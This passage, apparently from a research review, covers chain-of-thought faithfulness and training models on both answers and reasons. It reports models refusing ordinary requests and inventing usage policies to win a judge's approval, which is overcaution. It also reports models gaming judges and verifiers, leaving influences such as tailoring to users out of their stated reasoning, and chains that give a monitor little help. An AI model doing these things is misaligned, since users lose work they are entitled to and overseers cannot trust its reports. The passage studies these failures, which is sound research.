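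Later models still leave influences on their answers out of their stated reasons. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them clues about the user's views. The clues were either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Some clues stated the user's view and others only implied it.

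The researchers checked whether the reasoning chain recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the clue. If half of the answers match the user's preference and the chain records such a decision for 60% of those, the rate of unrecorded tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The rate of unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 percentage points.

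Some of the difference could be due to chance. The researchers counted an answer as following the clue if it took the user's side and the model had taken no firm side without the clue. A model that ignored the clue could still take that side by chance, and would then have no influence from the clue to record. If models ignore clues from tools more often, more of the answers counted as following those clues will be chance matches.

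*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the cue in the model's reasoning chain. The researchers insert, for example, an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They then check whether the model reports this influence. As the title indicates, the inserted text changes the output, but the models don't disclose it. A reasoning chain can therefore affect the answer while the explanation shown to the user gives a different reason.

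### Whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that cue-mention tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model, so an explanation may leave out the hint and still describe part of the real process.

When three small models took the test, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. Replacing those explanations with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for one model and hint type. The explanations had therefore affected some of the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

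The hint can also affect the answer through the explanation. A professor's opinion might lead a model to recall only facts that favour one option, and those facts might lead it to choose that option. Zaman and Srivastava found statistical evidence of such indirect effects. In such cases, the facts in the explanation do help cause the answer, but a reader still can't tell why the model chose those facts and ignored others.

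Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 explanations. They take the increase from generating more explanations as a sign that single explanations are often just incomplete. But if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 explanations would still have an 89% chance of including a mention, and a user normally sees only one. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, generating more explanations made little difference.

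Barez and colleagues also accept that a faithful explanation can leave things out, as long as it includes every critical cause. By that standard, an explanation that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful, even if the reasons it does give had some effect on the answer.

### Cutting or altering the chain

Another approach is to change the reasoning chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with an Anthropic model that had 175 billion parameters:

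- **Early answering:** they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** they put an error into one sentence and had the model write the rest of the chain again.
- **Filler:** they replaced the chain with rows of dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** they reworded the start of the chain and had the model continue.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct share with at least four is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer, so the altered step had affected its answer.

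The table gives results for four of the eight tests. The last two columns are 0 if the altered chains always lead to the same answer as the original, and higher if they often lead to a different one.

| | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
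| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer regardless of changes to its chain of thought. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without becoming more accurate.

Filler text didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't just using the extra text as time for hidden calculation. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, so its benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in its exact wording.

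On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing out any steps. Lanham and colleagues call its reasoning less faithful, but they point out that an explanation written after a model has settled on an answer can still be accurate. For example, someone who adds two numbers in their head and then writes out the same sum has described their method correctly, even though the writing did not produce the result.

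### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured separately whether a chain affects the answer and whether someone else could use it to find the answer. They calculate causal importance by cutting the chain after each token:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more.

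Suppose a chain has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, and their mean, the causal importance, is 0.30. If the probability is 0.9 after every token, causal importance is 0.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers remove the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. The chain is sufficient if the two answers match, whether or not they are correct. In the triangle example, the calculation would probably be sufficient, but its causal importance would be close to 0 if the hint had already determined the answer.

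Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. On a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model could become more accurate while its chains turned into vague plans with no intermediate grids.

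The researchers also trained a version that answered without writing any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, it was about as accurate as the version that wrote out its reasoning. On the other puzzles, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored an average of 18 points higher.

These results limit the argument by Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers also encourages sound reasoning. If a model can solve a puzzle without its chain of thought, a vague chain gets the same reward as a careful one, so training doesn't favour the careful one. The effect may differ in larger models and on harder problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps.

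### Where the chain states the answer

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a flaw in many tests that alter reasoning chains. Worked solutions in popular mathematics datasets usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%, but errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. Because the last third usually includes the answer line, this drop does not necessarily mean that the important calculation happens near the end.

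But when Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, and measured how often the model gave the correct answer:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
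| Qwen2.5-3B, wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct reasoning | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong reasoning | 99% | 5% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, although correct reasoning made models somewhat less likely to follow a wrong answer line. Larger models copied the line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed a wrong last line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time.

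A model that copies the last line of a finished solution may still use its reasoning when writing its own. Garcia also stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution, so the steps were helping it reach the answer. Tests that give a model a finished solution measure how it uses the steps when reading them, which may differ from how it uses them when writing.

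This affects how to interpret the earlier tests. The chains that Lanham and colleagues cut short often ended by naming the chosen option, so cutting off the last sentence could remove the answer as well as some reasoning. Their test with added mistakes has less of this problem, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the answer. Yu and colleagues removed the answer before measuring sufficiency, but they don't describe doing so for causal importance, so a high causal importance score could partly reflect a stated answer. A score near 0 is easier to interpret, because it means the model was likely to give its answer before it had read much of the chain.

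Garcia recommends that researchers first confirm that the model does worse without the chain, then record where the answer appears in the chain, and then test errors at the beginning, middle and end. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) takes a similar precaution by recording whether the correct answer still appears in each altered chain.

Removing even one line can have side effects. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the calculation, and Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but accuracy was still much lower than with the original line.

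### Agreement and cause

A model's stated reason can agree with its answer without having produced it. In the grid-puzzle study, Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the model's written rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, which they take as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the model's reasoning. But a model could also find the grid first and then write a rule to fit it. Researchers could test whether the rule produces the grid by changing the rule before the model draws the grid and checking whether the grid changes too.

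A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its answer is more informative than a match. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct value of 13 cm a few lines later without mentioning a correction. The model must have got the 13 some way other than the written calculation.

In their study of persuasive images, Lee and colleagues measured separately whether models' decisions agreed with their stated reasons and whether those reasons affected the decisions. Training on explanations by larger models increased agreement, but there was a trade-off with how strongly the decisions responded to image edits that weakened the cited evidence. A developer who measured only agreement would have missed this trade-off.

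The alterations also test different things depending on which model reads them. Taşaltı and colleagues adapted the tests by Lanham and colleagues for judges. The adapted tests show whether a judge notices errors, but not whether the model that wrote the solution relied on the altered steps.

### Checking reasons and predicting behaviour

One view is that a correct reason is valuable wherever it came from, because a user can check it. The triangle calculation proves that the perimeter is 30 cm even if the model took the answer from a professor. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that clear reasoning can help users decide whether to trust an answer, find errors and learn how to solve the problem.

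This works only if the user can check. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to get 4. A user who calculated the cosine could catch this, but one who only read the explanation might not. In the radiology study described earlier, better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

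The opposing view is that only a faithful reason shows what a model will do in a new case. The results with the medical hints support this. Someone who read only the justifications for the right answers would expect the same medical reasoning to work again, but changing the hint reversed most of the answers. Faithfulness also matters to people trying to fix a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes it for a road sign, and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for a fault in detection instead of classification.

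Many researchers rely on reasoning chains to explain a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it labelled 21.7% of them as doing this, for instance by reading the chain to diagnose errors.

An unproven reason can still help with prediction, so "only" is too strong. In the grid puzzles, o3 gave a correct test grid far more often when its rule used the intended idea than when it stated another valid rule, although nobody had shown that o3 used either kind of rule to produce the grids. This pattern can hold as long as new puzzles resemble the old ones. It may fail if the model relied on something the rule leaves out and that thing changes, as with the hints.

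Gema and colleagues measured how much the chains of thought helped a monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, recognise answers that a model had tailored to the user. With the chains, the monitor ranked a tailored response above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. This was only one or two percentage points better than without them when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably different when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points in both settings. Most of what the monitors could detect was therefore already visible in the conversation and the answer.

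A true and sufficient reason is enough for a single answer that a user can check. But someone who plans to rely on the model for new questions needs evidence about what changes its answers. The most direct way to get this evidence is to vary likely influences, such as hints, the order of options or the user's known opinions, and compare the answers.

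## Training models to be right on both counts

Developers can also use joint accuracy as a training target by rewarding a model only when both its answer and its reason pass a check. Checking only answers takes much less work, so it matters whether training on that check alone also leads models to give sound reasons.

### Answer-based and step-based feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a model with 70 billion parameters:

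- **Answer-based:** the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones with the right answer. They repeated this for up to five rounds. The only worked solutions it saw from people were five examples in the prompt.
- **Step-based:** the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

Annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. In the test, each model again generated 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen by majority vote on the answer or by a reward model that scores solutions. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

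| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Wrong-reason share | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 61 |
| Step-based | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 69 |
| Answer-based | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 | 73 |
| Step-based | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 | 81 |
| Answer-based, using the reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 | 81 |

The first two models gave about the same number of right answers, but the answer-based one had a much higher wrong-reason share. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

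The two measures diverged because answer-based training keeps any solution that ends in the right number. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model must find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but justified the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Answer-based training would still keep this solution because 12 is correct.

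The last row of the table is more surprising. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, and only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it was easier for the reward model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. Training the language model on these scores therefore gave it indirect feedback on its steps, without anyone labelling them.

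Bad reasoning is more likely to be rewarded outside mathematics, so this may work less well there. A system trained to satisfy users, for example, could learn to manipulate them.

Even in mathematics, giving a whole solution a single reward based on its answer reinforces many wrong steps and discourages many right ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were right. Answer-based rewards can still favour sound reasoning on average, as Wen and colleagues argued in connection with CoT-Pass@k.

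### PRIME and lucky guesses

Training on both counts requires a verifier, a model that checks each solution and decides whether it earns the reward. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers reject right answers with faulty derivations. In the paper's example, a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to be the correct area.

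Eighteen experts labelled a benchmark's solutions to university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering, and 16.98% were lucky guesses. The published scores imply that this was 429 of 2,527 solutions. The total includes solutions with wrong answers, so the wrong-reason share among correct answers must be higher. The rate is also not typical, because the researchers kept only solutions on which one verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, gave conflicting verdicts in eight attempts.

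Wang and colleagues then used GPT-OSS-120B to train two models. One version of each model earned a reward for every right answer, while the other earned it only if the verifier also approved the reasoning. The second version's average reward was therefore its joint accuracy as judged by the verifier. The table shows answer accuracy after training, in percent.

| Test | 8B model, answer only | 8B model, both | 14B model, answer only | 14B model, both |
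|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 30.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.2 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 50.7 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 26.9 | 31.0 | 41.3 | 31.6 |
| Average of all seven tests | 37.1 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 47.1 |

Checking the reasoning improved the answers on every test except SuperGPQA, where the larger model lost almost ten points. But Wang and colleagues scored only final answers after training, so the results don't show whether the reasons improved.

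The gains came with an imperfect verifier. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 45.9% of the benchmark's lucky guesses. It would probably catch more in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of solutions it found hard to judge. Verifiers built mainly to compare answers caught only 5% to 12%.

### Rewarding solutions with a rubric

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* did measure the reasoning after training. It uses the term "miracle steps" for sudden jumps to a correct result that the working doesn't support. The researchers suspected that the model was recalling answers. When they made it answer without working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% where they had other kinds of faulty reasoning. An answer-based reward encourages this shortcut as much as a real derivation.

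The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem, and trained a small reward model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these scores and another on answers alone.

After rubric-based training, the model produced at least one fully correct solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.7% after answer-based training. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model didn't check a necessary condition, such as a divisor being nonzero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions.

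Gemini also judged which solutions were fully correct. Since it had written the rubrics and scored the examples that trained the reward model, the trained model could have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. The researchers compared Gemini's judgments with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. That makes a large bias less likely, but occasional wrong approvals could still raise the score, as with CoT-Pass@k.

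### Learning to explain persuasive images

Lee and colleagues trained four small models to reproduce correct verdicts on whether images were persuasive, along with explanations written by a larger model from the same family. The larger model received each image, its message and the correct verdict, then wrote explanations for that verdict. Some explanations considered evidence on both sides and some on only one. They also varied in whether they focused on details or the whole scene.

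A reason counted as valid if it passed two checks. GPT-6 Astra judged whether the image supported the reason's claims, and GPT-5 judged whether the reason supported the model's own verdict. The table shows the average results for the four models, in percent.

| | RR | RW | WR | WW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| After training | 58.9 | 15.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 |

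The wrong-reason share fell from about 42% to 21%. But it stayed at about 29% for Phi-3.5-Vision, so that model's higher joint accuracy came almost entirely from more correct answers.

GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with people about whether a reason supported the verdict. GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at judging whether the image supported an explanation. In a separate check of 300 explanations, it accepted 9 of the 29 that people had rejected and rejected 33 of the 271 that people had accepted. Correcting for these error rates would make the improvement larger, with the share of explanations supported by the image rising from about 54% to 85% instead of from 61.5% to 79.3%. This assumes that the judge's error rates were the same before and after training.

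The table compares the trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't show what the explanations added to training on verdicts alone. Models trained only on verdicts were about as accurate when they answered directly, but their accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points when they had to explain first. When models were rewarded only for correct answers, the image supported their explanations 67.6% of the time on average, about 12 points less than when they were trained on explanations. Qwen was an exception, because rewarding correct answers raised its figure from 68.8% to 86.8%, above the 81.9% it reached with explanations.

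Even after training, a valid reason was a poor sign of a correct answer. Between 74% and 81% of each model's wrong verdicts came with a valid reason, and joint accuracy was within two points of what we would expect if answers and reasons were independent. Persuasiveness is partly subjective, so a true observation can often support either verdict.

The reasons also became less closely tied to the decisions. Image edits that weakened the cited evidence lowered a model's confidence in its verdict 75.1% of the time before training and 65.7% after. Irrelevant edits lowered it about half the time. The larger models had written their explanations to fit verdicts they already knew, and the small models may have learned to do the same.

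### When a model learns to satisfy the judge

When a model is rewarded for a judge's approval, training also reinforces the unsound reasons that the judge approves by mistake. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, 40 of them with sound reasons. The judge approves all 40 sound reasons and 8 of the 40 unsound ones, so measured joint accuracy is 48%. If the model then learns to write unsound reasons in a style that the judge approves 80% of the time, the judge approves 32 of the 40 unsound ones. Measured joint accuracy rises to 72%, although true joint accuracy is still 40%.

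Correcting for the judge's error rates won't help if those rates were measured before training. The judge now flags 8 of the 80 right answers, or 10%. Dividing by its old detection rate of 80% gives a wrong-reason share of 12.5%, but the true share is 50%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that revise themselves using a judge's feedback. A change that matched the judge's phrasing without adding substance raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. After the researchers adjusted the judge on 15 cases, it agreed with human labels on 80% of those cases but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

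Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment on general instructions, where the judges scored whole responses instead of stated reasons:

1. A strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. Some reasoned before giving a score and others gave it directly.
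3. Models trained to earn high scores from the smaller judges.
4. The strong judge, which took no part in that training, scored the results.

When the training judges scored responses directly, their scores kept rising while the strong judge's scores began to fall. When the training judges reasoned first, the strong judge's scores rose as well, but many of the responses were worthless. The models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, also rated such responses highly. On a creative writing test that it judged, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

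The trick wouldn't work on a mathematics problem with an answer key, because a refusal gives no answer to match against the key. Requiring a right answer, as PRIME's reward does, limits the damage, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reasons are correct, because a model could still learn to attach a convincing derivation to a guessed answer.

The two studies also differ on whether a judge's test results predict how well it works in training. Wang and colleagues found that five verifiers' accuracy on PRIME closely tracked the answer accuracy of the models trained with them (R² above 0.92). Liu and colleagues found that their two kinds of judge agreed with the strong judge to a similar extent on a fixed test but had very different effects in training. The answer key may explain the difference, since it leaves a model fewer ways to exploit a weak verifier. Five verifiers are too few to establish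 a general rule.

### Held-out judges and human checks

The usual precaution is to evaluate the trained model with a held-out judge, one that played no part in its training. This can reveal that the model has learned one judge's quirks, as it did with the judges that scored directly. But judges can share weaknesses, so approval from a second or third judge doesn't prove that the reasons are sound. Lee and colleagues were in a better position than most because their models learned from examples and never received rewards from the judges that later evaluated them.

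Changing how the reward combines step scores can also help. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method called PURE that uses the lowest step score instead of the total, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding easy, correct ones. However, a model can still benefit from a bad step that the judge mistakes for a good one.

Human checks are the most direct safeguard, provided that people read explanations the model wrote after training. The checks should focus on right answers whose reasons the judge approved, since these are the answers counted in the joint score. If people reject 10% of 200 of these answers, chosen at random, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

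Such a check is affordable for short explanations. Lee and colleagues estimate that having three people spend a minute each on one explanation costs $0.60, compared with about $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra. Having people check 200 explanations would therefore cost $120. Long mathematical solutions would cost far more to check because readers need expertise and much more time. Developers also need to repeat the check after further training, since the model may have learned new ways to satisfy the judge.
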